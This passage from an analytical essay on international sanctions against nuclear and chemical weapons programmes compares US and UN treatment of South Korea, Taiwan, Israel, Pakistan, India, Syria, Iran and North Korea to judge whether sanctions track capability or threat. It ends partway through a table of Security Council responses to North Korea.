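- Did the sender have lawful authority? A Council decision under Article 41 is the strongest basis, although Pakistan argued in 1998 that non-proliferation was outside the Council's competence. Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst note a dispute over whether any court can review the Council's decisions, so in practice states must treat them as valid. Sanctions under one country's own law have a weaker claim on everyone else. Russia objected in 2006 that such measures did not help when the Council was working on a joint approach.
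- Was the danger real? This depends on what the sender could reasonably have known at the time. North Korea had announced its test. The evidence against Iran was more disputed, and its representative cited more than 2,000 person-days of inspections and IAEA statements that there was no evidence of diversion.
- Were the measures in proportion to the danger? The Council aimed its first sanctions on Iran mainly at listed nuclear and missile goods, with exceptions for certain power-reactor equipment. China called them limited and reversible. The embargo on Iraq covered most trade, so it needed a much stronger justification.
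- Did the sender limit harm to civilians? The Council exempted medicine from the Iraqi embargo and allowed food under a notification procedure, but exemptions on paper do not guarantee that people can afford the goods, and researchers have since tried to measure the harm. In 2006 the American ambassador said that his concern was with North Korea's government and "not the starving and suffering people". Russia wanted the Council to weigh the humanitarian effects case by case. The Charter also considers bystanders outside the target, since Article 50 lets states with special economic problems caused by sanctions consult the Council.
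- Did the target have a way out? Russia argued that sanctions should not go on indefinitely and should end once the target meets the Council's demands. The resolutions on North Korea and Iran meet this test on paper. The one on Iraq meets it less well, because part of the embargo would end only with the Council's agreement, which a permanent member could withhold. Resolution 418 contained no terms for lifting the embargo on South Africa at all.

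A sender can pass some of these tests and fail others. Lawful authority is probably the least informative test, because the Council can authorise a harsh measure as easily as a mild one. Whether the target has any reason to comply depends more on whether the sanctions offer a way out.

### The complaint of double standards

The remaining test is equal treatment, which causes the most resentment. In the 1998 debate, the United Arab Emirates accused the Council of making an exception for Israel. Iran's representative also drew a contrast with Israel in 2006, saying that Iran had rejected nuclear weapons, accepted inspections and, unlike Israel, never attacked another UN member. North Korea complained that the Council ignored the American nuclear threat to it.

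Part of the complaint is that the Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five states keep weapons that it forbids its other members to have. Pakistan's representative dismissed Resolution 1172 as an attempt by those five to make their own arsenals look legitimate. The rest of the complaint is about uneven enforcement. Gambia, which described itself as a friend of both India and Pakistan, warned that states would follow the rules only if the rules applied equally to everyone.

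One reply is that selective enforcement still preserves the rule, because failing to punish a state is different from approving of what it did. Costa Rica took roughly this view in 1998. Its representative admitted that the Council had not protested against earlier nuclear tests "for reasons of global balance", but said this should not set a precedent. Canada warned that if India and Pakistan joined the official list of nuclear-weapon states, others would want to join too. The Council denied India and Pakistan that status but imposed no sanctions on them.

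Some evidence supports this reply. In the roundtable by Saunders and colleagues, Matthew Fuhrmann takes Miller's book to imply that far more than nine states would have nuclear weapons today without American non-proliferation policy. The United States made exceptions for much of the time that policy was in force, and most states still did not acquire nuclear weapons. This shows that a rule can survive some exceptions, though Miller writes about American pressure and says little about the Council.

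Whether governments still take an unevenly enforced rule seriously probably depends on which states escape punishment. When a state escapes because other governments discovered its bomb too late, the next state still has reason to expect punishment. But if only friends of the Security Council's five permanent members escape, other governments may conclude that the real rule is to stay on good terms with those five. They would then plan as if the threat explanation were true, regardless of what the Council declared in 1992.

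The reply also leaves the question of fairness open, because Iran was complaining about its own treatment, not about the number of nuclear states. A better answer is that Iran had promised not to build a bomb and had accepted inspections under the treaty, while Israel had not. But judging states this way rewards them for staying out of a treaty that its supporters want everyone to join.

### How far the wording reveals a motive

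Governments can vote for the same text for different reasons. When the Council sanctioned North Korea in 2006, the American ambassador wanted to send a message to "other would-be proliferators". Japan's representative stressed the danger of such weapons in the hands of a regime with a record of reckless behaviour. Britain's emphasised that North Korea had broken its treaty commitments. All three voted for Resolution 1718, so we cannot tell from its wording which of these reasons mattered most.

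The demands and the terms for lifting sanctions are usually better evidence of motive than the opening list of concerns, because a government can easily add to that list. Even if the terms are clear, the government may refuse to lift sanctions after the target has met them.

Legal texts reveal least about why some states escape sanctions. The Council published its reasons for sanctioning Iran, but it has no duty to explain why it never sanctioned Israel. A president who waives a penalty may have to give Congress a reason, but a government may avoid triggering the penalty at all by never acknowledging a friendly state's weapons programme. To find out whether a law would have been applied to a different state, one has to look at what happened when another state did much the same thing.

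## Comparing states with similar programmes and different relations to the sender

Researchers can't observe a sender's motive, but they can compare how it treats states with similar programmes and different relations to it, such as an ally and a rival that each want a plant for extracting plutonium. If the sender punishes only the rival, its relations with the target probably matter more than the capability. Researchers can also compare cases where the relations are similar but the programme differs, such as the sender's treatment of one partner before and after that partner tested a weapon.

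Following a single state over time often works best, because its neighbours, size and history stay roughly the same. No two programmes match exactly, though, and a handful of cases cannot show how often something happens. The comparison also has to include threats of sanctions, because allies that depend on the sender may give in before any sanctions begin. Most of the usable evidence concerns the United States, because it has declassified many of its records.

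### Allies under pressure: South Korea and Taiwan

South Korea is a difficult case for the threat explanation because it had sent troops to fight alongside the Americans in Vietnam and depended on the United States for its defence. William Burr's *The United States and South Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976, Part I* (2017), a collection of declassified documents, traces the country's bomb programme to the American decision in 1970 to withdraw 20,000 of the 63,000 troops stationed there. President Park Chung-hee began to doubt that the Americans would protect him. By late 1974 the Americans had learned that Park was negotiating to buy a reprocessing plant from France. In March 1975 the State Department wrote that its basic objective was to inhibit "to the fullest possible extent" any South Korean ability to build a nuclear explosive or the means of delivering it.

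The main American threat was to withhold $249 million in credits for South Korea's second nuclear reactor, Kori-2, if Seoul bought the French reprocessing plant. Habib and Lord, two senior State Department officials, proposed this warning in *Korean Reprocessing* (1975). The United States would also refuse to let South Korea reprocess American fuel and might reduce later nuclear cooperation. Habib and Lord ruled out breaking existing fuel contracts, ending all private nuclear trade or threatening the alliance. Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, chose this course in December 1975. Later that month he sounded more menacing when he wrote, in the State Department's *ROK Nuclear Reprocessing* (1975), that the basic question was whether South Korea would risk "mutuality of interest" with the United States as well as American nuclear help. He also offered to discuss helping South Korea make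 reactor fuel if it cancelled the purchase.

According to the Nautilus Institute's *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb*, Park ended the talks with France over the plant in January 1976 and suspended the weapons programme that December. South Korea had also ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in April 1975, but the United States had less influence on that decision. The historian Jang finds that the South Korean government had agreed to ratify by early March, before the Americans applied meaningful pressure. Canada had made ratification a condition of selling South Korea a reactor.

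The proliferation explanation predicts that even states with nothing to fear from the target will help. France and Canada had no reason to expect a South Korean attack, and both helped. France's representative at the IAEA said his country would accept cancellation if the French supplier recovered its costs. Canada was embarrassed that India had used a Canadian reactor to produce plutonium for its 1974 test.

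South Korean officials kept asking why the United States treated Japan differently, when Japan was buying a much larger reprocessing plant from France and had not yet ratified the treaty. American officials answered that Japan had made its plans earlier and had a bigger nuclear industry. The ambassador in Seoul, Richard Sneider, added that Japan "was not on the DMZ", the fortified border between the two Koreas. Habib and Lord noted in their memorandum that about fifteen states without nuclear weapons had small reprocessing plants or planned to get them. They singled out South Korea because of intelligence that Park had ordered a weapons programme and because of the country's location. A bomb there would upset the military balance with North Korea and alarm China, the Soviet Union and Japan.

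The comparison with Japan counts against the simplest version of the proliferation explanation, in which a sender objects equally to the same equipment everywhere. The Carter administration objected to Japan's plant in 1977 but soon agreed to a compromise that let it start work. In South Korea's case, the State Department's science bureau thought the evidence of the country's intentions was ambiguous, and asked how far the United States could legitimately push a treaty member to abandon a small plant that might be peaceful. Yet Myron Kratzer, a senior official in that bureau, had told a South Korean visitor that inspections would not settle the matter, because the basic American concern was a "plutonium facility physically present" in the country.

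Fear of a particular government therefore influenced the decision. Washington worried about a regional crisis and about an ally with the means to act alone, but hardly about a South Korean attack on the United States. Habib and Lord wrote that the other great powers would expect the Americans to restrain South Korea. This explanation is close to Kroenig's argument about military freedom, and it is probably the best alternative to the view that the United States objected to the spread of the bomb as such.

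Pressing South Korea also carried diplomatic risks. *Memorandum From Jan Lodal and David Elliott of the National Security Council* warned Kissinger that it might antagonise the South Koreans and irritate the French. The State Department kept its threats mostly within civilian nuclear trade, where they could hurt the programme without weakening the defence of South Korea. One would expect a sender that objects to the capability but values the ally to choose this kind of less damaging measure.

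Taiwan was even less able to resist American pressure. Its research reactor was the same Canadian model as the one that had produced the plutonium for India's test. *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s* (Burr, 2007) describes American protests in three successive years. In 1976 the United States found that Taiwan was trying to buy reprocessing equipment, and Taiwan promised to stop. Early in 1977, an inspector found an exit from the reactor's fuel pond that safeguards did not cover, which meant that someone might have removed fuel to extract plutonium.

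In March 1977 the United States demanded that Taiwan suspend the reactor, send its plutonium to the United States and end all work on enrichment, reprocessing and heavy water, which some reactors use to make plutonium from natural uranium. Taiwan also had to avoid any activity that the United States judged useful for a bomb. It accepted almost all of these demands within about two weeks. The State Department's *Editorial Note* records that President Carter wrote "Good" beside the news that Taiwan's nuclear institute had orders to end its heavy-water project and close a laboratory for handling radioactive material.

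Another dispute, in 1978, was over Taiwan's research on using lasers to enrich uranium. In a letter reproduced in the State Department's *Follow-up to Nuclear Team Visit* (1978), Secretary of State Cyrus Vance accepted that Taiwan had not deliberately evaded its agreement. But he warned that the United States would consider ending all nuclear exports if there were another such case, and said he already doubted whether it could support exports for two planned power reactors. Because Vance did not allege bad faith, his objection seems to have been mainly to the research itself, and few documents from the period support the proliferation explanation as directly.

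The main alternative explanation for American pressure on Taiwan is concern about relations with China. Burr writes that the Nixon administration generally treated proliferation as a minor issue before 1974, but watched Taiwan closely because a Taiwanese bomb would have endangered its new relationship with Beijing. This probably explains why Taiwan received such early attention, but not why the United States put similar pressure on South Korea. The Reagan administration also made Taiwan shut down the research reactor in 1988, nine years after Washington and Beijing established diplomatic relations.

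### Undeclared weapons: Israel and South Africa

The United States treated Israel much more gently, although Israel's programme was further advanced. When Nixon took office in 1969, he learned that Israel would soon have the bomb, and *Israel crosses the threshold* (Cohen and Burr, 2006) describes tense White House deliberations about what to do. That year, Nixon and the Israeli prime minister, Golda Meir, reached an unwritten understanding. According to Geronik (2018), Israel would remain vague about its nuclear status and would not test a weapon. The United States stopped pressing Israel to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty and ended American visits to the reactor at Dimona. According to a later memorandum by Habib and Lord, Israeli restrictions had weakened those visits, and Washington gave them up because it did not want any association with how Israel used the reactor.

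Six years later, the United States was threatening South Korea over a plant it had not yet received. If capability alone had determined US pressure, Israel should have faced more than South Korea, but it faced less. This may be because it was too late to stop Israel. In the decision rule, r falls towards zero once a state has nearly finished a weapon, and the sender may then lose a friend by imposing sanctions that achieve little.

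Rabinowitz and Miller (2015), in *Keeping the bombs in the basement*, develop this argument for Israel, South Africa and Pakistan, using declassified documents and interviews. They find that the United States tried to stop all three programmes despite its other interests in those countries. When it realised it had failed, it negotiated deals to prevent some combination of nuclear tests, public declarations, final weapons assembly and transfers of nuclear material to other states. It therefore tolerated an undeclared capability in return for limits on what the state did with it.

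These limits make sense if the sender's main worry is that other states will follow. In the roundtable by Saunders and colleagues, Coe cites President Kennedy's concern that Israel's reactor would lead Egypt to ask the Soviet Union for help with nuclear weapons. Keeping the Israeli programme quiet could reduce that danger even if it did not reduce the number of Israeli bombs.

A review of Rabinowitz's book *Bargaining on Nuclear Tests* describes the same deals less generously, as turning a "blind eye" to friendly states' programmes as long as they did not test. According to the review, the United States put wider strategic and commercial interests first, and a test by one of its Cold War allies might have embarrassed Washington. But avoiding embarrassment does not explain why the United States tried to stop these programmes before there was anything to hide, or why it asked for limits on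 transfers. Still, Washington gave up very little in these deals, so they suggest that it cared about the spread of nuclear weapons, but not that it would have sacrificed a valuable partnership to prevent it.

South Africa was under much heavier sanctions, but mostly because of apartheid. In 1977, after a Soviet satellite spotted what looked like a nuclear test site in the Kalahari Desert, the Soviet Union and the United States pressed South Africa not to test. Washington also withheld reactor fuel. South Africa went on to build six bombs, then dismantled them and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991. The UN lifted its arms embargo only in May 1994, after the first election in which all South Africans could vote.

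The embargo on South Africa outlasted its nuclear weapons and ended with a change of government, as the threat explanation predicts. But opposition to apartheid would produce the same pattern even if nobody feared a South African bomb. The case is more useful as a warning that sanctions on a state with a nuclear programme are not always a response to that programme.

### Pakistan before and after the invasion of Afghanistan

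Pakistan's relations with the United States changed sharply while its nuclear programme continued to advance. In April 1979 the Carter administration cut off aid because Pakistan was importing enrichment equipment. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, and within weeks Carter offered Pakistan $400 million, which its military ruler, Zia-ul-Haq, dismissed as "peanuts". In 1981 Congress suspended the aid ban for six years, and President Reagan agreed a $3.2 billion aid package.

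Pakistan had not stopped enriching uranium or become less likely to misuse a bomb, so reduced fear cannot explain the exemption. Instead, C rose: the United States stood to lose more by imposing sanctions because it needed Pakistan to get weapons to the Afghan resistance. The episode suggests that Washington objected to a Pakistani bomb but cared more about the war, although it is often cited as evidence that Washington does not mind friends having the bomb. In a 1984 letter, Reagan asked Zia to keep enrichment below five per cent. Pakistan exceeded that level, and the aid continued.

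The second cut-off came in October 1990, when President George H. W. Bush would not certify that Pakistan had no nuclear device. Soviet troops had left Afghanistan early the previous year, so the United States had much less to lose from sanctions. But American officials also believed that Pakistan had taken further steps towards a weapon during a crisis with India over Kashmir in the spring of 1990. Because these changes happened at about the same time, we cannot tell from the 1990 decision which mattered more. The 1981 exemption is easier to interpret because the programme was advancing at the time, which should have brought more pressure.

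Compared with South Korea, Pakistan could offer something the United States could not easily get elsewhere. Pakistan also depended less on American protection, so an American threat was less likely to work.

### India and Pakistan after the 1998 tests

India tested nuclear weapons on 11 and 13 May 1998, and the United States imposed sanctions on 13 May. Pakistan tested on 28 and 30 May, and the United States imposed sanctions on it on 30 May. The Glenn Amendment left President Clinton little choice but to impose them. The United States cut aid, arms sales and credit to both countries and opposed new World Bank loans except for basic human needs. Japan, a major donor to both, froze new loans and most grants. Canada, Australia, Germany and several other countries suspended aid or official contacts, while Britain, France and Russia imposed no economic sanctions of their own.

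These sanctions fit the proliferation explanation well. India had conducted a nuclear test, but its relations with the United States had not suddenly worsened, and neither Japan nor Canada had reason to expect an Indian attack. Pakistan received the same legal treatment as India, even though the two had very different relations with Washington during the Cold War.

The United States soon began to relax its sanctions on India and Pakistan. In July 1998 Congress exempted credit for food exports, which American farmers wanted to protect, and in November Clinton eased several other restrictions. George W. Bush waived the remaining test-related sanctions on 22 September 2001, eleven days after the 11 September attacks. Japan lifted its measures the following month. Neither India nor Pakistan had given up a weapon, joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty or signed the treaty banning nuclear tests,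 although both had said they would not test again.

The attacks explain the 2001 decision better for Pakistan than for India. The United States needed Pakistan's territory and airspace for the war in Afghanistan. But Bush's officials were already preparing to lift the sanctions on India before the attacks, because they wanted closer relations with it, partly as a counterweight to China. In both cases the United States lifted sanctions because of what it wanted from the country, and neither country accepted new limits on its weapons.

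The United States then went much further for India. Under an agreement announced in 2005 and completed in 2008, it resumed civilian nuclear trade, and India agreed to place 14 of its 22 power reactors under international inspection. India kept its weapons and could use the other eight reactors as it liked. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting countries formed in response to India's 1974 test, made an exception to its rules so that members could trade with India. Pakistan asked for a similar agreement, but Washington refused.

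India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in the same month and were both outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but the United States rewarded India, which it wanted as a partner. The two states also differed in their record of spreading nuclear technology. Pakistan's programme had supplied other states, as its engineer A. Q. Khan admitted in 2004, and India had no comparable record. A government that cared only about proliferation might therefore also have trusted India more.

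Supporters of the agreement could add that inspecting some of India's reactors was better than inspecting hardly any. Marvin Miller and Lawrence Scheinman argued in *Israel, India, and Pakistan* that these three states were unlikely to join the treaty as states without nuclear weapons, so the United States needed to engage them more fully in the non-proliferation system if it wanted to stop Iran and North Korea. Their argument is serious, but it applied to Pakistan too, arguably more so given what Khan had sold. The desire for a partnership with India seems a better explanation for why only India got a deal.

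### Chemical weapons: use and possession

Sanctions over chemical weapons follow a different pattern. Russia declared about 40,000 tonnes of chemical agents in the 1990s, and the United States helped pay to destroy them. Syria held a large stockpile for decades. A 2003 American sanctions law mentioned Syria's chemical weapons, but also its support for terrorist groups and its occupation of Lebanon. Many governments have suspected Egypt of keeping chemical weapons, and it has never signed the convention banning them, yet it has received large amounts of American aid.

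The main chemical weapons sanctions came after somebody used the weapons. The United States imposed sanctions on Russia in August 2018, after the nerve agent attack on the former spy Sergei Skripal in the English city of Salisbury. American, British and European sanctions followed the 2020 poisoning of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny. In February 2017, Russia and China vetoed UN sanctions on Syria over earlier chemical attacks. That April, after a sarin attack on the Syrian town of Khan Shaykhun, the United States put 271 employees of Syria's weapons research centre on its sanctions list.

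When a government uses a weapon, it gives outsiders direct evidence of what it will do with the capability, so this pattern supports the threat explanation. In Russia's case, however, senders may also have been reacting to the secret capability that the attack suggested it had kept after declaring its stockpile destroyed. Senders may also be defending a separate rule against using chemical weapons, whoever uses them. That rule has not protected all victims equally. Iraq used poison gas against Iranian troops and its own Kurdish population in the 1980s, when Washington saw Iraq as a useful barrier to Iran. The Reagan administration opposed a 1988 bill to impose sanctions on Iraq, and the bill failed.

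Syria also shows that a change of government can end such sanctions. In mid-2025, after rebels had overthrown Bashar al-Assad, the United States lifted most of its sanctions on the country, citing the new government. Inspectors were still looking for what remained of Assad's chemical weapons, and a sender focused on the capability would have wanted them to finish first.

A government could have the same motive for sanctioning one state for possessing nuclear weapons and another only after it uses chemical weapons, because a nuclear attack would do so much more harm. One chemical attack is unlikely to destroy a city, so the sender can perhaps wait for evidence of use, but waiting for the first nuclear attack would be reckless.

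### Scoring the cases

The table compares each case with three of the earlier predictions. "Capability" means the outcome matches the proliferation explanation, and "threat" means it matches the threat explanation, though a match does not prove the sender's motive.

The proliferation explanation usually fits the start of pressure but fits its relief much less often. The United States objected when friendly states moved towards a bomb, but often dropped its objections when it needed those states for something else. Few of these governments were enemies of the United States, so the cases provide little evidence about how it treats a hostile state that accepts limits.

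| Case | Treatment of a friend | Timing | Terms for relief | Strongest rival reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, 1974–76 | Capability: firm threats to an ally | Capability: after the French plant deal came to light | Capability: credits available if Seoul cancelled the plant | Washington feared a crisis on a dangerous border, and it let Japan reprocess |
| Taiwan, 1976–88 | Capability: repeated threats and intrusive inspections | Capability: after discoveries about its research | Capability: verified closure of facilities | Washington was protecting its relations with Beijing |
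| Israel after 1969 | Threat: no sanctions | No sanctions to date | No sanctions to lift | It was too late to stop the programme, and a quiet deal limited copying |
| South Africa, 1977–94 | Mixed: pressure not to test, but no full break | Threat: sanctions mainly followed its conduct | Threat: the UN embargo outlasted the bombs | Apartheid was the reason, whatever weapons it had |
| Pakistan, 1979–90 | Mixed: aid cut, restored and cut again | Mixed: the 1990 cut followed both a Soviet withdrawal and nuclear progress | Threat: aid returned while enrichment continued | Washington's fear had not changed, but it needed help in Afghanistan |
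| Pakistan, 1998–2001 | Capability: same legal penalties as India | Capability: within days of the tests | Threat: relief without disarmament | Washington needed its territory for a new war |
| India, 1998–2008 | Capability at first, then threat | Capability: within days of the tests | Threat: relief and nuclear trade without disarmament | India had a better record of not passing on technology |
| Syria and Russia, chemical weapons | Not tested: neither was a friend | Threat: mainly after use | Threat for Syria: relief after a change of government | Senders were defending a separate rule against use |

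## Following a case over time: Iran and North Korea

The UN sanctions on Iran and North Korea both date from 2006, so there are twenty years of decisions to examine. Political scientists study them using process tracing, in which they ask what happened shortly before each change in the sanctions, whether that event concerned the programme or the state's other conduct, and which governments supported the change. The answers help to show whether sanctions respond to the threat or to the capability, since the two explanations imply different timing and different terms for lifting sanctions.

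A government may plan sanctions for months and then use the latest event as the occasion to impose them, so timing alone can mislead. It also helps to look at events that could have led to sanctions but did not. Each sanctioning party needs a separate timeline, because the UN, the United States and the Europeans have sanctioned the same state for different reasons.

### Iran up to the 2015 deal

American sanctions on Iran predate the nuclear dispute. They began after Iranian students seized the US embassy in Tehran in 1979, and later presidents extended them, largely over Iran's support for armed groups abroad. By 1995 the United States had banned nearly all trade with Iran.

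The UN sanctions followed the programme much more closely. In 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed an undeclared enrichment plant at Natanz. Britain, France and Germany then persuaded Iran to suspend enrichment during talks, and the IAEA's board did not send the case to the Security Council. In August 2005 Iran restarted the process that turns uranium ore into the gas that centrifuges use, and in January 2006 it broke the inspectors' seals at Natanz. In February the board voted 27 to 3 to report Iran to the Council, with Russia, China, India and Egypt in favour.

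Iran also had a new and more hostile president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, who took office in August 2005, so the timing of the referral fits both explanations. The earlier delay is better evidence. The board already knew in 2003 that Iran had hidden nuclear work for years, which was a good reason to distrust it, but it put off the referral for as long as Iran kept enrichment suspended.

After its first sanctions in December 2006, the Council added more in 2007, 2008 and 2010. The 2010 measures were the toughest and banned the sale of tanks, combat aircraft and other heavy weapons to Iran. They came after Iran had admitted to building a second enrichment plant, inside a mountain at Fordow, and begun enriching uranium to nearly 20 per cent. In 2009, the government had also violently put down mass protests over a disputed election. The United States and the European Union later imposed human rights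 sanctions for this, but the Council did not.

The nuclear deal of July 2015 came close to showing which sanctions the senders would lift if Iran limited its nuclear programme and changed nothing else. Iran agreed that for fifteen years it would enrich to no more than 3.67 per cent and keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium. It also removed about two-thirds of its centrifuges and accepted wider inspections. In January 2016, once the IAEA had confirmed the first cuts, the UN, the European Union and the United States lifted or suspended most of their nuclear sanctions, even though Iran was still supporting Hezbollah in Lebanon and the Assad government in Syria.

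The United States kept its sanctions over terrorism, human rights and missiles, and most American firms still could not trade with Iran. It added new missile sanctions the day after the nuclear relief began. So the American government had both motives and kept them largely in separate laws, which let it trade away one set of sanctions and keep the other. The UN measures separated the two motives less clearly. The Council left its embargo on conventional arms in place for up to five more years, and USIP, an American institute that studies conflict, describes the promise to end it as a key incentive for Iran's nuclear cooperation.

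### The American exit and the European snapback

President Trump left the deal in May 2018, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to its limits. Some of his reasons concerned the capability. He objected that the limits would expire, that Iran could still enrich uranium and that inspectors could not go everywhere they needed to. He also complained that the deal ignored Iran's missiles and its support for armed groups. Two weeks later his secretary of state, Mike Pompeo, set out twelve demands for a new agreement. Three were about nuclear work, one was about missiles, and the other eight covered matters such as Iranian forces in Syria, support for the Houthis in Yemen and the release of detained Americans.

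The US exit from the nuclear deal is probably the clearest case in Iran's history for the threat explanation. The programme had shrunk and inspectors were at work, but the government in Washington had changed. A government worried only about the capability could also have disliked the deal's expiry dates, but it had little reason to bring back all the sanctions more than a decade before the main limits on enrichment ended.

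Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019 and was enriching uranium to 60 per cent by 2021. China's representative later told the Council that American pressure had "left Iran with no choice but to scale back its compliance". That goes too far, since Iran could have stayed within the limits and relied on European support, but nobody disputes that the American sanctions came first. This sequence makes it harder to classify sanctions by motive. The United States restored sanctions partly because of its view of Iran's government, Iran expanded its programme in response, and other senders then imposed sanctions because of the expansion.

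Those other senders used the snapback. Council Resolution 2231, which endorsed the 2015 deal, set out how it works:

1. A state taking part in the deal notifies the Council that it believes another participant has significantly failed to perform its commitments.
2. The Council has thirty days to pass a resolution that keeps the sanctions relief in place.
3. If no such resolution passes, the earlier UN sanctions return.

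Any permanent member that wants the sanctions back can veto the resolution that would keep them lifted, so the veto, which normally protects the target, works against it here.

The United States tried to use this procedure in 2020, two years after leaving the deal. It had first asked the Council to extend the arms embargo, but only the Dominican Republic voted with it. Most of the Council, including Britain, France and Germany, then said that the United States could not use the procedure because it was reserved for participants in the deal. The embargo ended that October.

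Five years later, on 28 August 2025, the same three European governments started the snapback themselves. In June the IAEA's board had found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, the United States joined in on 22 June, and Iran then restricted inspections. The Europeans offered to delay the sanctions if Iran resumed cooperation with the IAEA, addressed concerns about its uranium stockpile and returned to serious negotiations, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. Iran signed an agreement with the IAEA on 9 September. The Europeans did not think it was enough, and France's representative said that disclosing the uranium's location was a "minimal demand".

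The Council voted on 19 September on whether to keep the sanctions relief. Only Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted to keep it, while nine members voted against and two abstained, so the proposal failed without a veto. A week later, a Russian and Chinese proposal to extend the relief by six months failed by the same margin. The sanctions returned on 27 September. Iran's president called this "unfair, unjust, and illegal", and Iran said it would suspend its new agreement with the inspectors, as Davenport (2025) reported in *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*.

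The European governments faced the same target and had the same legal procedure available in 2020 and 2025, which makes their choices useful to compare. In 2020 Iran was enriching to about 4.5 per cent and inspectors could measure its stockpile. By 2025 it had far more dangerous material, which inspectors could no longer measure. Relations had also worsened. Iran had supplied Russia with drones for its war in Ukraine, which the Europeans saw as a threat to their own security. But the terms of their offer suggest that the nuclear programme mattered more. None of the three conditions mentioned drones, missiles or armed groups, so Iran could have postponed the sanctions while still arming Russia.

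The American position was broader. In the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*, the American representative said the measures addressed Iran's nuclear, missile and conventional arms programmes "as well as its support for terrorism". Woodward, Britain's ambassador, justified the same vote in *Iran’s nuclear escalation is a threat to international peace and security* by citing Iran's defiance of "the global non-proliferation regime".

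### War, partial relief and a missing stockpile

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began a much larger bombing campaign. Iran struck back across the region and effectively closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which Gulf states export much of their oil. On 11 March the Council condemned Iran's attacks on its Arab neighbours by 13 votes to none, according to the *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) from Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the Council's work. Russia and China allowed the condemnation to pass by abstaining, although they were already blocking the Council's work on the nuclear sanctions.

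A ceasefire in April led to a memorandum between the United States and Iran in June. Iran would at minimum dilute its enriched uranium, and the United States would waive sanctions without permanently ending them, according to AP's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026). The two sides gave themselves sixty days to negotiate the rest. Within days of the memorandum, the Trump administration granted the first relief, a waiver for sales of Iranian oil, according to ABC News' *US issues sanctions waivers on Iranian oil following MOU with Iran* (2026).

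The United States probably granted the waiver because the war and the closed strait had made continued pressure harder to sustain (a higher C in the decision rule), and the waiver helped to secure a way out. Inspectors had not verified any nuclear step by then, so the waiver was not a reward for a confirmed limit. Washington is also unlikely to have come to fear Iran less after nearly four months of war. The United States had treated Pakistan in much the same way after 1979, except that Pakistan was a partner and Iran was an enemy.

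France kept to stricter terms. At a Council meeting that summer, its representative demanded the reopening of the strait, an end to missile attacks and to support for groups such as Hamas and the Houthis, and an agreement that would keep Iran from ever getting a nuclear weapon. But according to the United Nations' *Non-proliferation*, an automatic transcript, he said that only the nuclear agreement would make it possible to consider lifting the UN sanctions. These terms suggest that France cared most about the nuclear programme, at least for the UN sanctions.

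The main nuclear worry is Iran's unverified stockpile of enriched uranium. The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched up to 60 per cent, a short technical step from weapons grade. France says this is enough for around ten bombs. The estimate dates from 13 June 2025, the day Israel's bombing began, and the agency cannot establish the stockpile's present size, composition or location, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). The UN's political chief, Rosemary DiCarlo, told the Council that inspectors had also lost track of Iran's centrifuge production, and that the agency did not think it could recover the missing information.

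It is therefore hard to say whether Iran's programme is more or less dangerous than before the strikes. The strikes damaged Iran's enrichment plants, so it may be able to produce less enriched uranium. But the government has been attacked twice and so has more reason to want a nuclear weapon, and outsiders would have less warning if it tried to build one.

### The dispute over whether the sanctions exist

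In September 2026 the IAEA's board reported Iran to the UN Security Council, the first such referral in twenty years (Kossaify, 2026, *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council*). After the 2006 referral, the Council issued a binding order to stop enriching uranium and then imposed sanctions. This time its members could not agree whether Iran was still on their agenda.

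States disagree about whether the old UN sanctions on Iran are back in force. Resolution 2231 was due to expire on 18 October 2025, ten years after the nuclear deal took effect, and the Security Council would then stop considering the Iranian nuclear issue. Seven weeks before that date, Britain, France and Germany invoked the resolution's "snapback" procedure for restoring the sanctions. They argue that the procedure requires only a notification from a participant in the deal, so the sanctions returned and bind every state. Russia and China reply that the three had broken their own commitments and had no right to use the procedure, so everything in the resolution expired on schedule.

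The European reading seems closer to the text. Russia's argument resembles the one that most of the Council, including the Europeans, used against the United States in 2020, but the Europeans, unlike the United States, had never left the deal. The dispute remains unsettled, and each government follows its own reading.

Russia and China could stop enforcement without winning the legal argument, because the committee that oversees the sanctions works by consensus. The committee has no chair. In April 2026 Russia and China rejected the candidates UN officials had proposed for its panel of experts, which was meant to investigate violations. They also opposed an American request to update the list of sanctioned people and firms.

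The United States then asked the Council to extend the panel's mandate for a year. On 17 September, 11 Council members voted in favour, Russia and China voted against, and Pakistan and Somalia abstained. The two vetoes ended the panel, which Nichols reported had never had any members. On the Western reading, the committee still exists because it has no fixed term.

Despite those two vetoes, most Council members still supported sanctions on Iran. Nine of the 15 members voted against keeping sanctions relief in 2025, and 11 voted to monitor the sanctions a year later, although five seats had changed hands in between.

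Western governments have started looking for a way to bypass the Council. By 1 October the United States was pressing for a new multilateral body to monitor the sanctions on Iran (Massoud, *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions*, 2026). One option would be to copy the team that a group of states set up to monitor sanctions on North Korea (AP, *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts*, 2026). Such a body could publish its findings but could not oblige Russia or China to act on them.

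### North Korea: from unanimity to a veto

North Korea's case is easier to trace because the country has tested its weapons openly and has also attacked South Korea in incidents unrelated to those tests.

| Event | Response of the UN Security Council |
|---|---|
| Second nuclear test, May 2009 | Wider arms ban, cargo inspections and a panel of experts, adopted unanimously |
| Sinking of the South Korean warship *Cheonan*, March 2010, with 46 deaths | A statement that condemned the attack without directly blaming North Korea |
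| Shelling of South Korea's Yeonpyeong Island, November 2010, with four deaths | None |
| Third nuclear test, February 2013 | Tighter limits on banking and cash transfers, adopted unanimously |
| Fourth and fifth nuclear tests, 2016 | Limits on exports of coal and other minerals, adopted unanimously |
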